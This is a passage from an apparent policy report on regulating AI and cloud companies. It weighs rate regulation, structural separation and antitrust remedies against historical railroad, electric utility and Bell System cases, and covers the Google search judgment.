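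Thierer's objection is strongest against government ownership of the leading companies, because a government with a half share would gain from their high prices. If the state owned half of the railroad in the earlier example, which collected $29 of rent on each carload of wheat, taxpayers would receive $14.50 a carload and the farmer would still pay $49. The objection is weaker against a public supplier that customers don't have to use, provided it doesn't get the power to keep other suppliers out.

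### Judging the fit

A commission could apply the formula to cloud computing more easily than to models, since it can count chips and read power bills. But chips age quickly, and most current complaints are about getting chips at all. A lower regulated price would make that shortage worse. Rewarding companies for the capital they own would also give them less reason to use their chips efficiently.

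Narrow price controls look more promising, such as limits on what cloud companies charge departing customers to transfer their data. These customers cannot shop around, because only their current provider can send out the data, and the cost of sending it is small and easy to measure. The European Union's Data Act is due to ban charges for switching clouds from January 2027. In 2024, as the rules approached, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped their transfer fees for customers who leave entirely.

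Commissions could also collect information well before setting prices. The 1906 railroad law let the Interstate Commerce Commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts. A similar rule for the largest cloud providers and AI developers would show what a chip-hour costs them, what they charge their own businesses for it, and whether the difference is economic rent.

Rate regulation suits AI models much less well than electricity. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, but a developer with a fixed price per token can save money by making its model do less reasoning on each question, or earn more by making it write longer answers. A commission that set prices would therefore have to police quality too, and decide which failed training runs customers should pay for. Electricity regulators faced a similar choice in the 1980s, when some refused to let utilities recover the full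 cost of expensive nuclear plants. Research cited by Lyon and Wilson found that other companies building reactors in the same states then cut back.

Goldstein and Salib think cost-based regulation of AI models would be a disaster even if the industry became a natural monopoly. Experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI, so the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. The leaders need to earn high profits for a while to make those bets worthwhile, and followers soon compete the profits away. On this view, the best response to some market power may be to do nothing for now.

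The Southern Railway's grain cars support the argument that rate regulation slows innovation, since the Interstate Commerce Commission delayed a cheaper service for years. Bell fits the argument less well. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 while regulators were setting its parent's prices, and telephone customers paid for much of the research. A secure income can therefore pay for inventions, though Bell was often slow to offer them to customers. The argument also depends on other AI developers staying close to the leader, which they might not manage if the leader kept its best model to itself.

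Some regulators have tried to avoid the defects of the cost formula with price caps. Britain introduced them for British Telecom in 1984, and the FCC adopted them for AT&T in 1989. The company may raise its prices each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, and it keeps whatever it saves beyond that, which gives it a reason to cut costs. The regulator has to guess the percentage in advance. Suppose a service's price and cost both start at $10, the regulator requires a 10 per cent price cut each year, and the cost halves every eight months. After a year the cap is $9 and the cost is about $3.50. A cap that far above cost would do nothing, and one based on an optimistic forecast could bankrupt the company if costs fell more slowly than expected.

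### Who pays for the data centre's power

Rate regulation already affects AI companies through the price of their electricity. After a commission sets a utility's revenue requirement, it divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, shops and factories. Data centres have made that division much more contentious, because utilities build lines and power stations to last 40 years for customers whose chips last about five years.

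Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a group of data centres and recovers it on the 40-year schedule with a 10 per cent return. If the data centres close after five years, the utility still has $875 million to recover. If its two million households covered the next year's depreciation and return, each would pay about $56.

Regulators have responded by requiring large customers to make long-term payment commitments. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved rules that require new data centres in American Electric Power's territory to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to twelve years. That November, Virginia's commission approved similar terms for Dominion Energy's largest customers, with fourteen-year contracts that begin in 2027. Requests to the Ohio utility for new data-centre supply fell from about 30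 gigawatts before the rules to about 13 gigawatts afterwards, which suggests that many had been speculative.

These contracts reduce the risk to households but don't eliminate it. In the $1 billion example, if a customer paid its full share for twelve years and then left, the utility would still have $700 million to recover, and it might not find another user for the lines.

Large customers can also lower everyone else's bills, as Insull understood, because they spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown most over the previous five years generally had smaller price increases. That result probably depends on spare capacity. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, holds an auction to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks.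 Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion, or 63 per cent, of the cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. Utilities pass that cost on to all their customers, and a special contract for a data centre's own wires does not reduce it.

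## Separating the network from the businesses that depend on it

Under a duty of equal treatment, a developer with its own applications can still overcharge rival applications for access to its model, as long as it nominally charges its own the same price. Structural separation forbids the owner of a bottleneck to own businesses that depend on it, so the developer would have to give up either the model or the applications.

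Separation removes a company's reason to favour its own business, which a non-discrimination duty only forbids. Suppose a railroad owns one of the coal mines it serves, and coal sells for $5 a ton at the port and costs $3 to mine and $1 to haul. If the railroad charges every mine $2.10 a ton, each independent mine loses 10 cents a ton and eventually closes or sells out. The railroad's own mine also loses 10 cents, but the railroad makes $1.10 on the haul, so the company as a whole earns $1. Every shipper still pays the same published rate. A railroad without mines would have no reason to set that rate, because doing so would drive away its customers.

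In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argues that separation is also easier to enforce than a ban on discrimination, because the regulator mainly has to know what a company owns rather than keep watching how it behaves. However, the coal railroads showed that ownership can be hard to determine too.

### The railroads that owned coal mines

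By 1900 six companies owned 90 per cent of the country's anthracite, the hard coal that heated many homes in the Northeast. Independent mines complained that the railroads would not give them enough cars. In what became known as the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying goods between states if they had mined or made the goods themselves, or had any interest in them, "direct or indirect".

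The Senate added the clause late and with little debate. Oil and gas companies got pipelines removed from it, and several senators won an exemption for timber because some railroads existed only to haul it. Coal got no exemption, although Pennsylvania had passed a law encouraging railroads to invest in mines.

The Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1909 but read it narrowly. A railroad could carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before the journey began, and owning shares in a coal company did not count as an interest in that company's coal. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western relied on a separate coal company, but the railroad's vice president was also the coal company's president, the two firms shared directors and an office building, and their contract effectively stopped the coal company from dealing with anyone else. The Court rejected that arrangement in 1915. In 1920 it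 used antitrust law to break up a holding company that owned both the Reading railroad and its coal business.

In 1936 the Supreme Court reopened the gap by letting US Steel own both a steelmaker and the railroad that served it, as long as the parent did not run the railroad as a mere extension of itself. Bethlehem Steel then rearranged its companies to fit the ruling. Its South Buffalo Railway also served 27 unrelated businesses, which all relied on a line that another manufacturer controlled. The government challenged the arrangement. In *United States v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1948), the Court expressed doubts about the 1936 decision but kept it, partly because a Senate committee had considered closing the gap in 1939 and found the change "far too drastic".

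Khan notes that railroads still dominated the coal business in the 1920s, which some people blamed on J. P. Morgan and other large banks that controlled interests in several companies. The commodities clause was short and clear, but it took more than a decade of lawsuits to enforce it effectively against coal-owning railroads, and it never fully covered parent companies that owned both a railroad and a coal company.

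### Dismantling the electric pyramids

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 put the parent companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could limit each one to a single connected electricity system and closely related businesses. The act allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above an operating company. Service firms within a group had to work for the group's operating companies at cost, which ended inflated fees.

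Most of the large holding companies refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in 1938, and they fought the break-up provisions until the Court upheld those in 1946. Between 1938 and 1958 the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18. Many of the operating companies became independent local utilities.

The act did not separate power stations from the wires that carried their power. A typical utility kept both, along with its local monopoly. A state commission still set its prices, and could now do so more easily because the company and its accounts were usually within one state.

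Congress repealed the act in 2005, after its structural rules had lasted about seventy years. The repeal took effect in February 2006, and the next month Berkshire Hathaway completed its purchase of PacifiCorp, which served six western states. Large utility mergers followed.

### Splitting the Bell System

By 1974 the Bell System had more than 80 per cent of the American market in each of local calls, long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Its rivals in long-distance calls and equipment depended on its local network. A long-distance company could not reach customers unless Bell's local exchanges connected its calls, and a manufacturer needed Bell to let its equipment onto the network. The Justice Department sued Bell that year, alleging that it had refused such connections and had steered most of its equipment purchases to Western Electric, its own manufacturing arm.

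William Baxter took over the department's antitrust division in 1981. He thought regulation had given Bell a motive to shut rivals out of businesses where it had more freedom over prices, because regulators limited what its local companies could earn. The Defense Department took AT&T's side, as it had in the 1950s, but Baxter promised to litigate "to the eyeballs".

AT&T settled in January 1982. It gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies, the "Baby Bells", on 1 January 1984. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The decree required the Baby Bells to give every long-distance carrier equal connections, and barred them from making equipment and from offering most long-distance and information services.

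Once the local companies were independent, they bought more of their equipment elsewhere. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

### What happened to invention

Many people feared that the split would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) tested this with patent records in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*. They compared two sets of the patent office's narrow technology groups: 232 in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and 6,144 related groups in which it had received fewer. Patenting in the two sets followed similar paths before 1982 and diverged afterwards.

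From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 31 per cent). That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all patents granted to American inventors. The increase came from companies outside the Bell System, with about 37 per cent of it from firms that had never patented before and most of the rest from firms already working on related technology.

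Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect on Bell itself by comparing its successors with a "synthetic Bell", a combination of the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before the settlement. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell, a drop equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average. By a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected.

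The estimated drop may be too large. IBM makes up nearly half of the synthetic Bell, and the government dropped its attempt to break up IBM on the day it settled with AT&T, which may have changed how IBM behaved. Patents are a rough measure of invention, but research spending in the telephone industry also jumped after the split. The economists found a similar 15 per cent rise in oil patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

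The study can't show how much of the increase came from separation alone, because the settlement also required equal connection. But regulators had tried many rules on Bell's conduct before 1984, and the increase was in addition to whatever those rules had achieved.

### What the split cost and how long it lasted

Households now had to deal with one company for local calls and another for long distance. Long-distance charges had helped to pay for local lines, and as competition made that harder to sustain, the FCC added a monthly charge to home telephone bills. The charge rose from $1 in 1985 to $3.50 in 1989. Judge Harold Greene, who supervised the settlement, spent years deciding what the Baby Bells could sell. He had to decide whether voicemail was an information service, and in 1988 he let them offer it.

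In 1996 AT&T voluntarily gave up Western Electric, spinning off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent. It did so partly because the Baby Bells were reluctant to buy from a company that was about to compete with them for local customers. A supplier that competes with its customers can lose sales, and this sometimes leads a company to separate the two businesses without being ordered to.

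The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the settlement's restrictions and let the Baby Bells into long distance once they had opened their local networks to competitors. By 2006 mergers had reduced the seven companies to three. One of them, SBC, bought its former parent in 2005 and took the AT&T name. Kshirsagar points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that telephone companies were not integrated into online businesses while the web economy was forming, which kept their networks open to companies such as online shops. If so, much of the benefit of separation came before it ended. Competition from cable and mobile companies also kept the mergers from restoring the old monopoly.

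In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer warn that the costs of a break-up can be enormous, and they do not treat their result as a general case for break-ups. They say a government should break up a company only if cheaper remedies would not work.

### Cloud companies and the labs they finance

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell computing to AI developers and also own stakes in some of them. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best account of these contracts. FTC staff used legal powers to obtain the companies' internal documents up to September 2024 for the report. The table adds some of the main deals since then.

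| Cloud company and lab | Reported investment by January 2025 | Later deals |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | October 2025: a stake of about 27 per cent, and OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | Expanded in April 2026 |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | October 2025: access to up to a million Google chips; expanded in April 2026 |
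| Amazon and OpenAI | None | November 2025: OpenAI agrees to buy $38 billion of cloud services over seven years |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | None | November 2025: Microsoft agrees to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic to buy $30 billion of cloud services |

In the early deals between cloud companies and AI labs, the lab agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic's 2023 contract committed it to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. If that computing cost Amazon 60 cents for every dollar of sales, Amazon would earn $1.6 billion in profit from the contract even if its shares in Anthropic became worthless. A venture capital fund earns no such profit, so a cloud company can afford to pay more for the same stake.

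The contracts also gave cloud companies a share of some labs' revenue and sometimes a right to be consulted on important decisions. Some contracts restricted a lab's dealings with other cloud companies. One cloud company wrote internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023 one cloud company could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips only for short periods.

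FTC staff did not decide whether any of this was illegal or measure its effect on competition. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

Kshirsagar describes the industry as a set of coalitions in which each lab is subordinate to one cloud company. That was fair in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both rent from several clouds, so a cloud company has less power to cut off a lab. The new problem is that one investor can hold stakes in competing labs, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Anthropic, and may gain less when the labs undercut each other.

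Google is more integrated than the others because it owns a business in nearly every layer. It designs its own chips, though other companies manufacture them, and it owns a cloud, the Gemini models, and the search engine and office software that use Gemini. It also rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so one of Gemini's main competitors depends on Google for both computing and capital.

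### What a supplier can see

A railroad could count a farmer's carloads, but it learned little about how he farmed. A company that sells access to an AI model can see how much each customer uses it, how fast that use is growing and often the requests the customer's software sends. Kshirsagar contrasts this with ordinary cloud computing, where Netflix rented Amazon's servers but wrote the software that made its service valuable. An application built on someone else's model also rents much of its reasoning. If the application succeeds, the model's developer learns this early and already owns the most important part.

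The evidence that suppliers copy their customers comes mostly from older technology. Narechania and Sitaraman cite complaints that Amazon's cloud business copied companies that ran on it. In 2019, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database service modelled on the open-source product MongoDB. Investors use the term "kill zone" for markets they avoid because a large platform might copy companies there. But MongoDB was a popular public product, so Amazon did not need private data to see that it was worth imitating. Similarly, before Anthropic launched its own coding assistant, it could see from the press that such products were selling well.

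FTC staff found that the cloud contracts could give the investor information about a lab's models, finances, customer numbers and plans for new chips, which the investor could use to build competing products. Developers usually promise business customers not to train models on their data, but that promise may not stop developers from studying how much those customers buy. A rule that kept sales records away from product teams would help, but outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was obeying it, which is the strongest reason to prefer separation to a duty of good conduct.

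### What separation would cost

Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating cloud computing from the layers above it. Cloud companies would sell computing power to any customer, as a utility sells electricity, and could not favour their own models or applications. If "the layers above" includes every application, Microsoft would have to separate its Azure cloud from Office, and Google its cloud from its search engine. A narrower version would separate cloud computing only from frontier models and from large stakes in the companies that train them.

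Chicago School economists, who persuaded American officials and courts to relax their view of such combinations in the 1980s, would object that common ownership can lower prices. Suppose a cloud company is the only supplier of computing for some service, each use costs the company $2, and customers buy 10 million uses, less 1 million for each dollar of the price.

| Who sells the application | Cloud company's price per use | Price to customers | Uses |
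|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company itself | – | $6 | 4 million |
| One separate company | $6 | $8 | 2 million |
| Many competing companies | $6 | $6 | 4 million |

A separate application company with no competitors adds its own markup to the cloud company's, so customers pay more and buy less. If application companies compete, separation costs customers nothing, and the cloud company earns its full $16 million without owning an application company. On this argument, it has no reason to exclude any of them.

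Baxter's point about Bell explains why a cloud company might shut out competing applications. If a regulator capped the price of computing at $2.50 per use, customers would buy 7.5 million uses through competing applications and the cloud company would earn $3.75 million. If it could shut those applications out and sell its own at $6, it would earn $16 million again. No regulator caps cloud prices today, so this motive is weaker in AI than it was in telephones. It would appear if a commission began setting the price of a chip-hour, so price control would make separation more necessary.

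Cloud companies also have a motive to use a popular model to sell computing. Several told FTC staff that having leading models on their platforms attracted customers. A company with exclusive rights to such a model could win business from a better or cheaper cloud.

Another objection is that labs need the cloud companies' money, because few investors can provide as much as the leading developers now need. Congress accepted a similar argument in 1906 when it exempted the timber railroads. But labs can also raise money elsewhere. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in 2025. A ban on all cloud investment would probably slow the labs down, while a ban on exclusive terms and on access to a lab's confidential information would harm them much less.

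Integration has also produced Nvidia's main challengers, the cloud companies' own AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have helped shape some of them, and one company told FTC staff that joint design had improved performance for the price. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that chips and cloud computing may work better under one owner, and say a regulator could keep the two together but separate them from models. Amazon and Anthropic already design chips together as separate companies. Google's chips are a harder case for separation because Google first built them for its own services, and an independent cloud company might not have taken the risk.

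### Where to draw the line

The separation between models and applications would be the hardest to define. ChatGPT is an application, but the model behind it can search the web, write and run code, and remember earlier conversations, and each of these was once a product that someone else could sell. A regulator setting this boundary would face the problem Judge Greene had with voicemail every time a new model was released.

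TSMC manufactures chips but does not design its own, so customers can share their designs without helping a competitor. Even so, TSMC gave Apple priority over other customers during the 2021 shortage. Separation removes a company's motive to favour its own business, but not its motive to favour its biggest customer, so a duty to treat customers equally would still be useful.

The line between cloud computing and frontier models is the easiest of the new ones to define. A cloud company sells time on chips, a developer trains models, and a regulator can find out who trained a model and who owns shares in the developer. Under a rule separating the two businesses, cloud companies could still resell other firms' models, provided they owned none of those firms. The rule would be simplest to apply to Amazon, whose own models are a small part of its business, and most disruptive for Google, which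 has built Gemini into its search engine.

The coal cases suggest that a law's wording on ownership would matter most. A law that covered only the company operating the cloud would let Alphabet, Google's parent, put its cloud and its AI lab into two subsidiaries and keep both, as Bethlehem did with its railroad and its steel mill.

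## Antitrust law, refusals to deal and forced licensing

Antitrust law already covers AI, while common carriage, price control and structural separation would mostly need new laws to do so. The Justice Department and the FTC can sue an AI company under statutes from 1890 and 1914. Customers and competitors can sue too, and collect three times their losses if they win.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolising a market and making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The rule on agreements may also limit what rival AI developers can promise one another about safety. The Clayton Act of 1914 added a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition. None of these rules makes size illegal. To win a monopolisation case, a plaintiff has to show that the company gained or kept its position by shutting out competitors, not just by having a better product or good luck.

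The railroad that charged farmers $49 to haul a carload of wheat would not violate antitrust law if it had simply built the only track into town. If it bought the river landing and closed it so that farmers could no longer use the wagon route, the government could sue. McNish points out that the owner of a natural monopoly can dominate a market without doing anything that antitrust law forbids.

### A holding company and a letter

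In 1901 James J. Hill and J. P. Morgan controlled the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, two railroads that ran roughly parallel from Minnesota to the Pacific coast. After a fight with Edward Harriman over the Northern Pacific, the two sides put most of the shares in both railroads into a new holding company, Northern Securities. The Justice Department sued in March 1902, and in 1904 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the combination was illegal. The government only had to show that the combination had the power to end competition between the two lines, not that rates had risen. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that, on this reasoning, two rival stagecoach drivers who became partners would be criminals.

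The ruling stopped owners from using a holding company to get around the Sherman Act, but it did little to separate these two railroads. Northern Securities distributed the railroad shares to its shareholders in proportion to their stakes, so Hill and Morgan's group kept large holdings in both lines. The railroads merged in 1970 with the government's approval.

AT&T avoided a similar fight in 1913. It had bought control of Western Union and was buying independent telephone companies. In December, Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general promising that the company would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies and let independents use its long-distance lines.

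The Kingsbury Commitment gave the government quick results, but its terms were narrow. Independents had to pay for the connecting line and an extra fee, and they gained no connection to Bell's local exchanges, so a shopkeeper in a town with two systems still needed two telephones. The Justice Department later let AT&T buy a competitor if it gave up an equal number of telephones elsewhere, which allowed the two sides to swap territory until each had towns to itself. Officials accepted terms that suited AT&T and many independents better than they suited customers.

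### Bridges, power lines and telephone exchanges

Antitrust law normally lets a company choose its customers. Three cases about transport, electricity and telephones established the main exceptions for bottlenecks.

The first concerned St. Louis, where about two dozen railroads met at the Mississippi. Fourteen of them owned the Terminal Railroad Association, which had acquired both railroad bridges and the main ferry company. A railroad outside the group had no practical way to cross the river there without using its competitors' property. In 1912 the Supreme Court ordered the association to admit any other railroad as an owner on fair terms and to serve nonmembers on similar terms.

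Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When a few of them decided to run their own local systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought from someone else. It owned the only transmission lines that could reach some of these towns. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1973.

The long-distance company MCI sued AT&T in 1974 for refusing to connect some of MCI's services to AT&T's local exchanges. The jury's award came to $1.8 billion after trebling. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit agreed in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983) that AT&T had broken the law by refusing the connections, but it ordered a new trial on damages. The second jury's award came to about $113 million after trebling.

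That ruling gave the clearest version of the essential-facility test. According to Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, a plaintiff has to show four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

MCI met all four conditions. AT&T controlled the local exchanges, nobody could afford to wire every city again, AT&T had refused the connections, and it was already providing similar ones to its own long-distance business.

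### What *Trinko* changed

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, New York's established local telephone company, to give competitors access to its network and to the computer system that processed their orders. In late 1999 competitors complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled. Verizon paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act on behalf of customers like itself.

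In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the suit, three of them because they thought the wrong party had brought it. The other six gave reasons that apply well beyond telephones. They said that forcing a company to share what made it successful may discourage both the company and its rivals from investing. They also said that judges would have to act as "central planners" and set prices and terms, which they do badly, and that competitors who have to negotiate with each other may collude.

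The U.S. Supreme Court kept a narrow exception, based on a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the resort's four mountains and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It cancelled the ticket, then refused to sell its own lift tickets to the smaller company, even at full retail price. Giving up profitable sales suggested that it expected to gain more by weakening its rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, objected to a price that regulators had based on cost, and did not otherwise sell the parts of its network that rivals wanted.

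The six justices declined to recognise or reject the essential-facility test, and said it served no purpose where an agency could already order access. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* says the ruling put the test's survival in doubt. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law-journal critique, objects that the ruling requires courts to defer to a monopolist's choice of whom to deal with.

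*Trinko* also suggests a risk in having Congress impose common carriage on AI, because even a weakly enforced duty to serve everyone could make it harder for a developer's customers to win an antitrust case. The 1996 Act expressly preserved the antitrust laws, but the Court still treated the regulators' power as a reason not to extend them.

### Clouds and models under the four-part test

| What a plaintiff must show | Large cloud provider | Frontier model developer |
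|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls it | No: three large sellers, none with most of the market | No: the lead has changed hands several times since 2023 |
| Rivals can't duplicate it | Partly: data centres cost billions, but xAI built one quickly | Partly: open models follow within three to ten months |
| The owner has denied access | Sometimes: a startup waited for chips behind a favoured partner | Sometimes: Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access |
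| Access is feasible | Yes: the company already sells it | Yes through an API, but disputed for weights and dangerous abilities |

Both cases fail at the start because no single company has a monopoly. A customer who can't afford to leave one cloud might argue that this cloud is its own market. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1992, in a case brought by repair firms after Kodak refused to sell them parts for its copiers. Courts have usually rejected this argument when customers already knew about the restrictions when they first bought.

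Windsurf's complaint looks strong except on the question of monopoly. Anthropic had sold the startup access voluntarily, went on selling the same product to others, and had a competing coding assistant. These facts are closer to Aspen than to Verizon. If Anthropic were the only developer with a model good enough for coding, a cut-off like this could be illegal, unless a real shortage of chips or another legitimate business reason explained it.

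A request for the model's weights would be much less likely to succeed. Closed developers do not sell their weights to the public, so the weights resemble the parts of Verizon's network that it had never offered to customers. The law also gives a cautious monopolist an odd incentive never to sell access to its best model, because selling access and later withdrawing it is riskier.

### The patents Bell gave away

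In its 1949 suit against AT&T, the Justice Department sought to split off Western Electric and divide it into three competing manufacturers, and to make Bell's telephone companies buy their equipment through competitive bidding. The much weaker consent decree of January 1956 instead required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties, and barred it from most businesses outside telecommunications.

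The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of American patents then in force. Bell Labs had done much basic science and war work, so 58 per cent of the patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell did not compete.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. A new patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so the economists counted how often other companies cited Bell's patents and compared these counts with citations to closely matched patents that Bell didn't own. If the decree had made no difference, citations to the two groups should have followed similar paths.

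In the 2017 version of their paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found that other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose 17 per cent in the first five years, or by about 1,000. They valued the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Citations rose 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies. This fits the idea that small firms had found it hardest to negotiate licences. Bell built less on its own patents afterwards, but this decline was smaller than the increase among others.

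There was no such increase in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit targeted. Western Electric made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment and sold it to Bell's own operating companies, which controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities. Those companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made. A manufacturer could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Federal regulators began opening the network to other companies' equipment in 1968, and the 1984 break-up later gave the local companies a reason to buy elsewhere.

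Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, argues that the decree only formalised what AT&T was already doing. Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs, so AT&T had little reason to charge much for patents. But citations jumped after the decree, which should not have happened if anyone could already get the patents easily. Langlois may be closer to the truth about large companies, whose response was small. The lawsuit probably also affected AT&T before it ended. Bell began licensing the transistor widely in 1952, and Watzinger and colleagues conclude from a separate case study that the suit sped up the transistor's spread. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, called the suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

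### What a licence would mean for AI

Patents are public, so a patent licence removes only a legal barrier. AI developers protect their most valuable work mostly by keeping it secret, so a decree that freed their patents would accomplish little. A court would have to order them to hand over assets such as training methods, data or weights.

The answers a model gives, which customers can already see, may be the closest thing to Bell's patents. A court could cancel a developer's ban on distillation, the use of those answers to train other models, without making the developer disclose any secrets. This would help competitors catch up, though the developer might respond by selling its best model to fewer customers.

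A licence for a model's weights would be worth less as the weights aged. Under the assumptions used earlier, free weights would save a newcomer about $1.2 billion if the model were a year old and $140 million if it were two years old. Current weights would be worth the most, but a developer that had to give them away on the day of release would struggle to recover its training costs, because it would compete with companies that had paid nothing for training. Sharing year-old weights would do little harm to developers' incentive to train new models, but it would also add little, since open models are already less than a year behind. Forced licensing would matter much more if open models fell further behind or the leaders stopped selling their best models.

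Bell had less to lose from licensing its patents than an AI developer would from licensing its technology. Its regulated telephone rates covered the cost of research, and most of the new uses of its patents were in industries it had not entered. AI developers sell to nearly every industry, and no commission guarantees them a return.

A company with free weights still has to rent chips, often from a cloud company that owns a competing model or part of a competing lab. The telephone-equipment result suggests that if the cloud company gave it poor service, the weights would be of little use, as free telephone patents were in 1957. The gains would probably go to users who need little computing power or have their own, such as universities and makers of specialised software.

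Licensing weights is also more dangerous than licensing patents, because the licensee gets a finished model rather than an explanation of how to build something. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Each company that receives the weights is another place they could be stolen from. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, and an order to license the weights of a model like that would have given competitors more than Anthropic chose to give its selected partners. A court could limit licences to companies that pass a security inspection, but a judge would then have to decide what counts as secure, and the justices in *Trinko* thought courts do that kind of supervision badly.

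### The Google search judgment

After *Trinko*, a company is more likely to get access to a competitor's assets as the remedy for some other violation than by suing over a refusal to share them. The Google search case is the best current example. The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that it had illegally protected its monopoly by paying companies such as Apple and Samsung to make it the default search engine. Google paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*).

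In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals weren't exclusive (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but by the remedies hearing they were a central subject. He thought chatbots might yet seriously challenge Google, which no rival search engine had done.

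The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lasts six years and already regulates AI products. Google may not require phone makers that want its app store to carry its Gemini app, or stop them from carrying a competitor's AI product. Deals that make its products the default can last only a year. Google must also give approved competitors parts of its web index and some of the user data behind two of its ranking models, at marginal cost. Competitors may use the data in AI products as well as search engines.

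The judgment does not extend to AI models. Google's duty to share user data excludes trade secrets such as algorithms and "post-trained LLMs", which are language models that have completed their final stage of training. Competitors' temporary right to use Google's search results might transfer best to AI. A competitor may buy results for up to 40 per cent of its American queries in the first year, and that limit falls over five years while the competitor builds its own system. A similar order against a dominant AI developer could let a rival answer some requests with the leader's model until its own was ready, without the leader having to hand over its weights.

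Both sides have criticised the result. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, complains that Google kept the tool it had used to break the law. In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) also expects the limits on default deals to achieve little, but thinks data sharing could work if the court's technical committee enforces it well. A Google competitor helped fund the research behind that article. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to build Gemini into its Siri assistant.

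The appeals court could still change the outcome in either direction. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants it to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the monopoly finding reversed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May the trial judge refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal because it was still months from starting. More than five and a half years after the lawsuit began, competitors had received none of the data.

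### Nvidia, Arm and the European cases

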